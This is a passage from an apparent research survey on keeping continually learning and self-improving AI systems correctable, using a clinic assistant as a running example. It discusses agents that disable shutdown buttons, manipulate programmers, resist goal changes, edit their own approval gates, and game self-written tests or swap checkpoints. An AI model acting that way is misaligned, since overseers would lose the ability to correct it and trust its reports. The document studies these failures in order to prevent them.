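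The clinic could instead limit changes in behaviour, such as how often patients report chest pain or how long they wait before seeking help. Behaviour is observable, and a limit on it would have caught the video app. But it would also count good changes as failures, such as the assistant persuading many more people with chest pain to call an ambulance. A strict limit would also preserve bad habits that people had before the system was introduced.

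People's considered preferences are closer to what matters. These are the preferences they would stand by after reflection, with accurate information and without pressure. A person may click on outrageous posts every evening and still wish the app showed fewer of them. Clicks and ratings don't capture this wish, and a survey captures it only in part, because the system may already have influenced the answers.

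*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) asks which preferences a system should serve when a person's preferences change. It argues that common training methods implicitly reward systems for influencing people's preferences or keeping them from changing. Choosing the preferences a person holds at a particular moment doesn't solve the problem. Recommendations might gradually lead one person to take up running and another to distrust all doctors. Neither wanted the change beforehand, and both are now glad of it. Both changes are therefore wrong by their initial preferences and fine by their present ones. Carroll and colleagues' natural shift doesn't distinguish the two cases either, since random videos would probably have produced neither change.

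The two cases differ partly in how the change came about. The runner may have seen accurate information and tried something for herself, while the other person may have seen only one side of a question. Krueger and colleagues likewise do not want to prevent changes that result from good arguments or evidence. They would rather remove a system's incentive to change people's preferences than give it an incentive to preserve them. But a developer would need to know a great deal about each person to judge how a preference formed, and people disagree about what counts as a fair argument.

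A workable compromise is to use behaviour to raise an alarm and considered preferences to decide what to do about it. Let $q_t$ be some measure of the people who use the learning system, and $q_t^{\text{ref}}$ the same measure in a comparable group who do not. The operator investigates whenever

$$\lvert q_t - q_t^{\text{ref}} \rvert > \varepsilon_q$$

The experiment on X suggests that people who have switched a system off are a poor reference group, because they may keep the habits it gave them. The reference group should be people who have never used the learning version, chosen at random before that version starts.

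A vendor with 30 clinics could give five of them a frozen assistant and compare how often patients with chest pain call an ambulance in each group. If the rates differed, doctors could decide which group was acting more sensibly, and the vendor could ask patients whether they had understood the advice. This judgement is relatively easy in medicine because nearly everyone wants to survive a heart attack. For a news feed, the same comparison could show that the system had changed people's politics, but nobody could tell from the data whether the change was legitimate.

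## Whether a learning system stays open to correction

If doctors decide that the learning assistant is giving worse advice than the frozen one, someone has to correct it, and the correction has to work. On this definition, people control a learning system if they can correct it now and will still be able to after it has learned more. A correction can teach the system to do something no earlier version did, such as respond to a new drug warning, while rollback can only restore an earlier version.

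Let $c$ be a correction of fixed size, such as 50 rewritten replies, $U_t$ the update rule in force at time $t$, and $s$ the system's score on fresh examples of the behaviour in question. The requirement is

$$s\big(U_t(f_t, c)\big) - s(f_t) \ge g_{\min} \quad \text{for every } t$$

The tester has to teach something new each time, because a system that already follows a rule has nothing to gain from learning it.

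A system can fail by resisting correction, for example by hiding a fault or disabling the stop button. It can also fail by accepting every correction but being unable to learn from it.

### Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction. At a minimum, it must:

- tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
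- not manipulate or deceive them;
- repair safety measures that break, or at least report the fault;
- preserve their ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or creates other agents.

An agent pursuing almost any goal has a reason to resist being shut down or having its goal changed, because it would then achieve less of its current goal. This is true even if the agent knows that its programmers meant to give it a different goal. Soares and colleagues doubt that penalties for deception would solve this, because the agent would still have a reason to search for forms of manipulation that the penalties don't cover.

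"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) studies a small version of the problem. An agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent should pursue an ordinary goal $U_N$ unless they press the button, and a shutdown goal $U_S$ if they do. Suppose the agent expects 10 points if it keeps running and 4 if it shuts down, and the programmers are equally likely to press the button or not. It then expects 7 points on average, so it would give up one point of $U_N$ to disable the button and get 9. If shutting down earned 15 points instead of 4, the agent would try to make the programmers press the button, perhaps by misbehaving.

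Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had proposed making an AI indifferent to such an intervention. His scenario was a guard with a finger on a detonator, which fails as a safeguard if the AI can take control of the detonator or the guard. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent receives a compensating payment on shutdown, which depends on its first action $a$:

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed};\, a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{pressed};\, a]$$

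In the example, $f$ is 6, so the agent expects 10 points whether or not anyone presses the button, and it won't give up anything to influence the decision.

The proposal has two serious defects. First, the agent has no reason to keep its successors correctable. Suppose building a helper that ignores shutdown commands would raise $U_N$ from 10 to 10.1 but lower $U_S$ from 4 to −1,000. The payment would rise to 1,010.1 to compensate, so the agent would build the helper. This matters for a learning system because each update produces a successor.

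Second, the agent may "manage the news". Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5 points. If it builds a small arm that presses the shutdown button on tails, it expects 10. The bonus for shutdown equals the agent's average score when it isn't shut down, and with the arm in place that average is 10, because the agent keeps running only on heads. Soares and colleagues think a different kind of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix this defect, but they find the first defect harder to fix.

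*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) replaces a single combined goal with five separate ones, which are deference, preserving access to the off switch, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself. The goals are ranked, with weights far enough apart that task reward can't outweigh safety. Nayebi proves an upper limit on the probability of a safety violation, which also covers agents that create other agents and holds even when the goals are learned imperfectly. The guarantee depends on the learned goals staying accurate, which is hard to ensure in a system whose parameters keep changing.

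These results concern agents that plan ahead to maximise a stated goal. The clinic's assistant is not clearly such an agent, and it can't reach the nurse's button in the messaging software. Resistance to correction is a more realistic concern for an agent that can edit files, run code and influence its own training data.

### Learning to avoid the stop button

A system that has no information about its operators' intentions can still learn to avoid interruption, because interruption reduces its reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains on half of its trips outside, and someone has to shut the robot down and bring it in. The average reward for a trip is therefore 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner wanted it to go out.

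Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks actions. Let $\pi$ be that policy, $I(h)$ the chance that the situation $h$ calls for an interruption, and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ the policy that then takes over. The agent picks action $a$ with probability

$$\theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid h) + \big(1 - \theta_t I(h)\big)\,\pi(a \mid h)$$

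where $\theta_t$ is the chance that an attempted interruption succeeds. An agent is safely interruptible if, for any pattern of interruptions, $\theta_t$ can rise towards 1 while $\pi$ still becomes as good as the best policy for the uninterrupted task. The agent ends up acting as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, so it has no reason to avoid or seek interruption.

Whether this holds depends on the update rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that estimate the long-run reward $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$. After receiving reward $r$ and reaching state $s'$, they move the estimate towards

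$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{next}})$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Q-learning uses the best action available in the new state. Sarsa is "on-policy", which means that it uses the action the agent actually takes next, even if an operator forced it.

In one of Orseau and Armstrong's examples, an agent can stay in a state that gives a reward of 0.9 per step, or move to one that gives 1 but where an operator may force an action that gives no reward. With $\gamma = 0.5$, staying is worth 1.8 and moving is worth 2 without interruptions. If at least half the interruptions succeed, moving is worth no more than 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns to stay where the operator can't interrupt it, while Q-learning still learns that moving is worth 2. Sarsa can be made safe with a small change, so that after an interruption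 it updates with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one.

The proof for Q-learning requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, so the button must sometimes fail. In one permitted schedule, it fails with probability $c/\ln t$ after $t$ steps, where $c$ is at most 1. With $c = 1$, the probability of failure is still about 7% after a million steps. A smaller $c$ makes failures rarer but leaves the agent fewer chances to explore. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, can easily be made safe. These methods include PPO, which is commonly used to train language models on human feedback.

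Discarding the interrupted episodes isn't a reliable shortcut, because it can bias learning too, as Cursor found when it discarded Composer's invalid tool calls.

Safe interruptibility also covers only part of what the clinic needs. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward is already correct, so the agent has nothing to learn from an interruption. If the nurse diverts all messages to staff because the assistant has stopped mentioning ambulances, a safely interruptible assistant will give the same advice when she switches it back on.

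### When an agent would change its own goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, asked what an agent would do if it could rewrite its own goals at any time. The answer depends on how it evaluates the future:

| Agent | Judges the future by | Foresees how the change will affect its later actions | Attitude to changing its goals |
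|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future goals | Makes no difference | Seeks it |
| Ignorant | Its current goals | No | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its current goals | Yes | Avoids it |

Suppose a chess program discovers a command that replaces its goal with one that always gives the maximum score. The hedonistic agent uses the command because every future would then get that score. The ignorant agent might use it by accident. The realistic agent does not use it, because it predicts that it would then stop trying to win at chess, which is a bad outcome under its current goal. It accepts only changes that are harmless under that goal, such as running the same strategy faster.

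None of the three agents is open to correction in the sense the clinic needs. The hedonistic agent accepts new goals, but only ones that are easier to satisfy. Everitt and colleagues warn that the realistic agent, the safest of the three if its goal is right, will resist its designers' attempts to fix a wrong one. If its designers intend its goal to change as it learns about people's values, it may even resist that change by turning itself into an agent that can no longer learn, including from correction.

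The theorems cover only changes an agent makes to itself, so the warning about resistance to changes people make to it is an inference from them. The theorems also assume perfect rationality. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that the option to self-modify is no longer harmless when an agent's rationality is limited, as it is in any real system.

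### Networks that stop learning

A network can also lose its ability to learn even if it has no goal or plan. This is called loss of plasticity, and it differs from catastrophic forgetting because the network fails to learn new tasks rather than forgetting old ones.

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network could keep learning over a long series of equally difficult tasks. In each task, the network learned to distinguish two kinds of object, such as cats and houses, from 1,200 images, then classified 200 new ones. It got up to 88% right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task it did about as well as a simple linear model or worse, depending on the step size.

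In a second experiment, a larger network learned to recognise 100 kinds of object, five more at a time, with all the earlier images still available. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same images, but by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. In a third, a simulated four-legged robot trained with PPO learned to walk. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, although nothing in its surroundings had changed. By 20 million steps it was failing every attempt.

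Many units in these networks had become almost inactive or redundant. Continual backpropagation addresses this by keeping a running average of how much each unit contributes to the next layer and periodically replacing the least useful unit with a new random one. The new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so the replacement doesn't disturb what the network already does. In the 100-object experiment, replacing about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates was enough to eliminate the loss of the ability to learn. Penalising large weights also helped in many cases, while several popular training techniques made the problem worse.

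These networks were small, and Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same effect in language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. The models trained on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens of each at a time. After each full rotation, the researchers trained a copy on Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned, and discarded it. Every model eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese, though the effect was fairly small and larger models held out longer. For a model with $P$ weights, the decline began after about

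$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \times P^{0.83}$$

blocks of 5 billion tokens. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. The formula predicts a start at about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion weights and 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. This roughly fits *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), which found worse results from fine-tuning billion-weight models after more than 2 trillion tokens of initial training, but no consistent effect at 2 trillion tokens in models with 7 billion.

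If the formula holds at that scale, the vendor's initial training is a bigger problem than the clinic's nightly training. For a model with 8 billion weights, the decline would begin at about 10 trillion tokens. A vendor that starts with such a model after 15 trillion tokens of initial training would already be past that point, and a million tokens a night would add only 0.002% a year. A company that trained on 2 billion tokens every five hours would add 3.5 trillion a year. Both calculations apply the formula to a model 25 times larger than any that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested. They found the same decline in three small models trained on all eight languages mixed together, so it can occur without abrupt changes of task. No single internal measurement explained the decline, so direct tests of learning are the best way to detect it.

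### Compliance plus teachability

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that a self-modifying agent is safe only if it behaves acceptably now and remains "teachable", meaning that after any self-modifications its controls permit, it can still absorb new human information into its beliefs and decisions. They call the loss of this ability structural incorrigibility. For example, an agent might gradually give less weight to human corrections because they reduce its task reward, while still passing every behavioural test.

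This June 2026 position paper relies on a theorem from the same researchers' *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) and has none of its own. The theorem concerns the set of all models an agent could reach by modifying itself, and uses a standard measure of that set's capacity, roughly how many different patterns it can fit. The agent is guaranteed to be able to learn from a finite amount of data, whatever the data's distribution, if and only if this capacity has an upper limit. For example, an agent that keeps adding terms to a formula because each one improves the fit may end up able to fit anything, including noise. It could then no longer determine which formula is right from a limited number of examples.

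The theorem assumes that data come independently from one fixed distribution, and it mostly covers one kind of self-modification at a time. A new warning about a drug violates the first assumption because it changes which answers are correct.

More importantly, the theorem doesn't cover the failure that Wang and colleagues fear most, which is that an agent can no longer be taught. In learning theory, an agent succeeds if it gets close to the best model in the set it can represent. An agent that has come to represent only one model has minimal capacity and succeeds trivially, even though no correction can change it. The theorem shows that unlimited growth in capacity is dangerous, but the claim that a safe agent must stay teachable remains a definition with arguments in its favour.

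The paper's experiment adds little. The researchers gave the same small correction to a classifier that had stopped training at a set limit and to one that had kept training. The correction improved accuracy by 0.0050 (error range 0.0039) in the first and 0.0044 (error range 0.0033) in the second. Neither classifier changed how it learned.

Their proposed audits are more useful. An auditor gives the system a fixed batch of corrections and measures whether its behaviour changes generally or only on those examples. The clinic's vendor could do this every month with a copy of the assistant, much as Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues did with Vietnamese. The vendor would teach the copy an invented rule, such as sending every message about a fictional drug to a nurse, test it on differently worded messages, and then delete the copy. The vendor should also teach the tested version the same rule for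 comparison, since some rules are harder to learn than others. The audit would be less reliable for an agent that could recognise it and cooperate only during audits.

### A system that anyone can correct

If the assistant accepted every correction, no matter who supplied it, it would fully meet the definition. But a patient could then write that the clinic now shares medical records with relatives on request, and the assistant would start sharing them.

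*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) expresses the problem mathematically by defining an agent's plasticity as the amount of information that flows from its observations to its actions. This is broader than the ability to learn new tasks. The paper proves that an agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, which is the environment's capacity to influence the agent. If an assistant obeys a yes-or-no instruction in every message, each message controls one bit of its behaviour, whoever wrote it. Making a system easier to influence therefore gives more power to everyone who can reach it, unless something distinguishes the nurse from a stranger.

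*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate authorities, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction. Orseau and Armstrong likewise mean only interruptions that the designers have specified, for example by a digitally signed message. The ISO definition also requires an authorised controller.

The definition therefore has to state who may correct what. Let $A_b$ be the people authorised to change behaviour $b$, and $g_t(c, p)$ the change in that behaviour when person $p$ supplies correction $c$. Then

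$$g_t(c,p) \ge g_{\min} \ \text{ if } p \in A_b, \qquad |g_t(c,p)| \le \varepsilon_b \ \text{ if } p \notin A_b$$

The clinic might let receptionists change the length of replies but let only the medical director change emergency advice. The vendor would have to enforce these permissions before training, because the weights don't record who wrote each example. Even then, training on the receptionists' permitted corrections could accidentally remove the advice to call an ambulance, so the vendor would also have to measure how each person's corrections affect every protected behaviour, as well as the behaviour they meant to change.

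### Correction against persistence

Openness to correction also conflicts with making safety behaviour persist. The penalty that protects important weights during later training resists the medical director's corrections as strongly as it resists other changes. If the original emergency advice was wrong, the penalty makes it harder to fix.

Continual backpropagation counters the loss of plasticity by replacing the units that contribute least on average, so it may replace a unit that matters only in a rare emergency. Dohare and colleagues did not test for this, but a vendor using the method would need to.

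Corrections may also fail to last. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) found that training a model back to an earlier stage was easier than training it forward to a later one, in every model and dataset tested. The proposed reason is that initial training uses far more data than alignment training. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), the same research also found that models trained on more good examples behaved better at first but deteriorated faster when later trained on bad ones. Training on more examples of a correction may therefore not make it last longer, and the clinic should repeat its tests after the next few weeks of ordinary learning.

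The clinic could reduce the conflict by preventing nightly learning from changing emergency advice and using a slower procedure for those changes, which would require the medical director's signature and a full set of tests. After each change, the vendor would have to update the reference version, or its monitors would flag the correction as a fault.

This arrangement still relies on the medical director's judgement. If she mistakenly ordered the assistant to stop recommending ambulances, a fully corrigible assistant would comply, and one that refused would be overriding the person authorised to correct it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* describes it as an unsolved problem to design agents that defer to legitimate authority but still refuse misuse.

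## Systems that change how they improve themselves

The medical director's corrections work because the vendor's software determines whose corrections count and how the assistant learns from them. If the assistant could rewrite that software, it could change both. Recursive self-improvement involves such changes. Testing the assistant's replies may not reveal them until later updates take effect.

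### Policy, learning choices and the mechanism above them

Pu and colleagues divide a learning system into three parts. The policy $h$ is whatever does the task, such as a model with its prompts, memory and tools. The learning choices $B$ shape how the policy learns, for example which data it trains on. The mechanism $U$ revises those choices. With $E$ for new experience and $F$ for feedback on performance and on earlier attempts to improve, one cycle is

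$$h_{t+1} = \mathcal{A}_{B_t}(h_t, E_{t+1}), \qquad (B_{t+1}, U_{t+1}) = U_t(B_t, h_{t+1}, F_{t+1})$$

Here $\mathcal{A}_B$ is the update rule, and $U$ is one level above it. $U$ appears on both sides of the second equation because it can produce its own replacement, which then runs the next cycle.

Three versions of a coding agent show the difference. All three have the same fault, which is that they submit code without testing it.

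- The first agent adds an instruction to its own prompt to run tests before submitting. This changes $h$.
- The second changes the rule that selects its training examples, so that it trains on more corrected cases of missed tests. This changes $B$, and the change affects every policy it trains later.
- The third changes how it revises such rules. It used to adjust the selection rule directly from a count of failures, and now it searches over several candidate rules. This changes $U$.

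In each case the task, the acceptance criteria and the budget stay fixed, and people outside the system set the criteria.

A component's function determines which part it belongs to. A prompt about running tests belongs to $h$, while a prompt that selects training data belongs to $B$, even if both are in the same file. Many systems that people call self-improving never change $U$. Promptbreeder, for example, evolves task prompts and the prompts that rewrite them, but it uses a fixed procedure to revise the rewriting prompts. At the clinic, $U$ is currently the vendor's engineers, who sometimes change which corrections the assistant trains on.

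### Three claims that need different evidence

Pu and colleagues distinguish claims about the effect of one update, about what later versions inherit, and about a revised mechanism for producing updates. Comparing a system before and after an update can support only the first kind of claim. To support the second, developers have to show that later versions still contain the change, use it and benefit from it. To support the third, they have to show that the new mechanism produces better updates than the old one would have.

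Suppose a coding agent solves 40% of its test tasks and reaches 50% after ten rounds of self-improvement. It then adopts a new mechanism for improving itself and reaches 62% after ten more rounds. The larger gain doesn't show that the new mechanism is better, because the second run started from a better agent and may have used more computation. A fair test would start two copies from the 50% agent, one with the old mechanism and one with the new, and give both the same tasks and amount of computation. If the copy with the old mechanism reaches 61%, the new mechanism added only one percentage point.

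Few researchers run this test. Pu and colleagues cite a review that found 26 studies of recursive self-improvement that claimed to have improved an improvement procedure. Only four of them compared earlier and later versions of the procedure from the same starting points with matched budgets.

If tonight's version of a clinic's assistant tells patients with chest pain to call an ambulance, the clinic has evidence about the safety of that version. To trust a new mechanism for improving the assistant, the clinic would need to test the versions the mechanism goes on to produce and check that staff can still stop and correct them.

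These checks cover two separate properties. Pu and colleagues use "controllability" to mean that interventions have their intended effect, and "human control" to mean that authorised people can inspect, redirect, interrupt and correct the system. If the vendor can reliably adjust the assistant's caution by changing its internal values, but nobody at the clinic can ask for this, the assistant is controllable but not under the clinic's control. Conversely, the clinic might have a caution setting that no longer has any effect. Some language models recover from changes to their internal values partway through an answer. This makes the intervention ineffective, but it doesn't show that the model is deliberately resisting.

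### The Gödel machine

The strictest standard for changing $U$ is a proof that the change is an improvement. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* describes a program that starts with a goal, called a utility function, and axioms describing its hardware and its own initial code. Part of the program searches for a proof that a particular rewrite of the code would be useful according to the utility function. When it finds one, the program makes the rewrite, which can replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

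Schmidhuber argues that each rewrite is globally optimal, because the program must first prove that switching now is better than continuing to search for other rewrites. But the rewrite is optimal only relative to the program's axioms and utility function. If the utility function rewards short replies and gives no credit for telling users to call an ambulance, the program could prove that a harmful rewrite is useful. It also can't make a beneficial change unless it can prove the benefit.

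### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a problem for agents that rely on proofs to approve their successors. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in a formal system $T$, that the action is safe. It plans to hand over to a more capable successor that follows the same rule.

1. The agent can't check the successor's future actions one by one, because the successor will face new situations and find proofs that the agent has not found.
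2. It therefore needs a general argument: the successor acts only when $T$ proves an action safe, whatever $T$ proves is true, and so the successor's actions will be safe.
3. To use this argument, $T$ has to prove, for every relevant statement $X$, that if $T$ proves $X$ then $X$ is true.
4. Löb's theorem makes this impossible in general. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) gives the theorem for any system at least as strong as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers:

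$$\text{if } T \vdash (\text{Prov}(X) \to X), \text{ then } T \vdash X$$

Suppose a formal system $T$ that can reason about its own proofs could show that if it has a proof of "deleting the backups is safe", then the statement is true. By Löb's theorem, $T$ would then prove that deleting the backups is safe. A system that could show this for every statement would therefore prove every statement, including false ones.

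The agent has this difficulty even if the successor reasons exactly as it does. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the agent cannot affirm that its own reasoning is sound even before the modification. It can affirm the soundness of a successor that uses a weaker proof system, but if every successor's system is weaker than the last, a long series of improvements will eventually produce one that can prove very little.

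Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave two constructions that avoid this decline. In both, every agent in an infinite series can justify activating the next, and none falls below a set level of proving power. A commenter on So8res's *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI paper* suggested that each agent could check that its successor has the same restrictions, but noted that the agents could then never improve their underlying logic.

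Later work changes the logic or drops the requirement for proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves in this way, and offers two logics that avoid the problem. Demski, in *Understanding Trust*, instead studies agents that maximise expected utility. He looks for properties that "tile", that is, persist as agents modify themselves, and sketches basic results for several versions of one decision theory. He aims to ensure that a capable system has no motive to remove its safeguards, directly or by manipulating people.

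*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) raises a more practical objection to relying on proof. An agent's proofs about the world depend on assumed probabilities, including the probability that its own memory is reliable, so they are no more trustworthy than statistical estimates. Nobody can prove from axioms what patients will write next month, for example. The objection does not apply to pure mathematics, and proofs about small pieces of software can still be useful.

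### Limiting what an agent can become

Wang and colleagues replace the proof of usefulness with the limit on capacity mentioned in the previous section. They measure the capacity of a family of models by its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. For example, each rule in a family might label a message urgent if its score exceeds a threshold, with a different threshold for each rule. The family can label a single message either way. But if two messages have different scores, no rule labels only the lower-scoring one urgent, so the family's VC dimension is 1.

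Let $\mathcal{G}_{\text{reach}}$ contain every model that an agent could reach under its own procedure for accepting changes. In these terms, their theorem guarantees learning from a finite amount of data if and only if there is some finite $K$ with

$$\text{VC}(\mathcal{G}_{\text{reach}}) \le K$$

The limit on VC dimension must apply to the whole family of models the agent could move to. Any single fixed model has a VC dimension of zero, even when the agent could move to any model and the family's VC dimension is therefore unlimited.

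Wang and colleagues turn this into a rule with two gates. The first requires every accepted model to come from a family of capacity at most $K$, chosen before anyone looks at the test data. The second requires a large enough fall in the measured error rate $\hat{R}$:

$$\hat{R}(\text{new}) \le \hat{R}(\text{old}) - (2\varepsilon + \tau)$$

Each measured rate may be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$, so this guarantees, with high probability, a real improvement of at least $\tau$. It also limits the number of updates. If the error rate starts at 10%, the best model in the family has an error rate of 4%, and $\tau$ is one percentage point, the agent can make at most six updates.

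The guarantee requires a lot of data. Ignoring a constant factor, $\varepsilon$ is about $\sqrt{K/n}$ for $n$ test examples. With a capacity $K$ of 1,000 and a million examples, $\varepsilon$ is about 3.2 percentage points, so the gate rejects any measured improvement below 6.3 points. If a language model with 8 billion weights has a capacity of about 8 billion, reducing $\varepsilon$ to even five points would take about 3 trillion labelled examples. Wang and colleagues accept that large models often generalise much better than such worst-case calculations suggest.

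The theorem has limited relevance to safety. The clinic's assistant has a fixed number of weights, each stored to a fixed precision, so nightly training can reach only a finite number of models. This family of models therefore has a finite VC dimension, but training can still remove the ambulance advice. The second gate might not preserve that advice, because it tracks the average error rate, which can stay low despite a rare but dangerous fault.

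Capacity limits help keep test scores meaningful, because an agent that keeps adding tools and memories until it passes a fixed set of tests may be overfitting to those tests. But someone still has to choose tests that measure safety.

### Agents that edit their own improvement procedure

Existing systems use tests instead of proofs. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) is a coding agent that edits its own code. It keeps an archive of its versions and can build on earlier ones, so an unpromising version can still lead to a good one. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, its score rose from 20% to 50%. But it cannot change how it maintains the archive, chooses which version to modify or generates instructions for the next change.

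*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets the system edit more of this procedure. A hyperagent combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which modifies both the task agent and itself. The underlying language models and the evaluation stay fixed. In the main experiments, the method of choosing which version to modify is also fixed.

Hyperagents improved at coding, reviewing papers, designing rewards for robots and grading mathematics. They also developed ways to remember what they had tried and track their performance. Meta agents developed on paper review and robotics were still good at producing agents that grade Olympiad-level mathematics. When the researchers separated the two components, the transferred meta agent accounted for nearly all of this benefit. This is good evidence that the improvement procedure itself had improved. Zhang and colleagues say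 they have not shown unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

The table compares these two systems with SICA, another coding agent from 2025, and with three systems from 2026, mostly as Pu and colleagues describe them. A harness is the software around a model, including its prompts and tools.

| System | What it changes | What stays fixed | Test of the changed improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Its code, prompts and tools | How it selects from its archive | None separate from the agent's other changes |
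| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own code | Archive, choice of parent, instruction generator | No separate $U$ to revise |
| Hyperagents | Task agent and meta agent | Models, evaluation, choice of parent | Comparison with a fixed meta agent, and transfer to a new task |
| Evo² | Harnesses, and the model that proposes changes to them | Model doing the task, search procedure | Trained against untrained proposer |
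| MASS | Workflows and weights | Outer loop | None that separates the improver from the model doing the task |
| Dream-RSI | The program that decides what to explore | Discovery agent and evaluator | Comparison with fixed exploration |

SICA's score on 50 software tasks rose from 17% to a peak of 53% over 15 rounds of self-editing, at a cost of about $7,000. The gain is large, but SICA has no comparison run in which the editor stays fixed, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better editing. Evo² makes that comparison, but its cost figures leave out the training of the improved proposer.

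The evidence is weaker still for robots. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes robots that learned better behaviour and even better learning procedures, but it reports no physical study that isolated a gain from recursion. Each trial takes time on a robot and wears it down, so researchers can't test thousands of versions as they can with code.

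### How far companies had automated AI research in 2026

AI companies run a larger version of the same loop, in which models help build their successors while people still make some of the decisions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, OpenAI says its researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol throughout development, from debugging training systems to running experiments. Tokens generated per researcher more than doubled with this model, but that measures how much researchers used AI, not how much faster the research advanced.

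GPT-5.6 Sol also carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from a rather vague instruction. In Pu and colleagues' terms, this shows that one model can update another, but not that the method of producing updates has improved. According to the same article, Anthropic said in June 2026 that full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its successor without human help, had not yet happened but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Anthropic also said that its model Claude could handle incremental work between major changes of approach, and that people made only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction. Those decisions could still be the most important ones.

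Agents have been less successful at inventing methods. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had models including Claude Fable 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol do research without internet access. The models differed greatly in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. But none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the ideas that worked best resembled published ones. According to Pu and colleagues, a system that searches for high-scoring research ideas may also settle on simpler ones, which raise the average score without improving the best result.

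Pu and colleagues also note that a research agent may control the experiments, the scoring and the report, so its reviewers may have no independent evidence. Anyone who plans to approve updates by reading an agent's own account of them may face the same problem. *Evaluations and Measurement* (MINT Research, 2026) describes CRUX, a Princeton evaluation project in which researchers graded agents' attempts at questions from the researchers' own unpublished work and rejected the resulting papers.

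### Keeping approval outside the system

Wang and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the agent can't weaken the two gates. If the agent can change them, the gates need a safeguard, which then needs its own safeguard, and so on. Wang and colleagues suggest requiring every change to a gate to preserve the same capacity limit, but they don't claim to have solved this regress.

Pu and colleagues propose to stop it by keeping final approval, top-level permissions and the power to restore an earlier version outside what the system can change. The system may suggest a new safeguard, but it should not be the only one to approve it. For the clinic's assistant, no update, however well it scored, would be able to change who signs off on updates or delete the checkpoints.

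Several findings support the proposal. In one study that Pu and colleagues review, systems that wrote their own tests could keep passing them while sealed tests showed that their performance in use was getting worse. Tests from outside the system reduced the decline. In a benchmark where agents train models, researchers caught contamination with test material and unauthorised checkpoint swaps. In Roesner and Kohno's rigged agents, a fault can survive many rounds of self-editing, which makes an independent power of recovery valuable. Hyperagents improved considerably while their evaluation stayed fixed, so a protected boundary doesn't have to prevent progress.

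However, Pu and colleagues infer the rule from cases of tampering and have not tested it. The boundary also has to cover more than files. If the assistant writes the summary that the manager reads before approving an update, it can influence the decision without touching the approval software. Everitt and colleagues doubt that designers could keep highly intelligent agents from finding ways to modify themselves, and think it is more robust to build agents that have no incentive to do so.

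A fixed gate also gives the system a fixed target. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that if updates can be arbitrary programs, no automatic gate that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and reject everything else. The proof constructs an update that runs a copy of the gate on the update's own code, then performs badly if the gate approves it and well if the gate rejects it. Adding randomness to the gate doesn't help.

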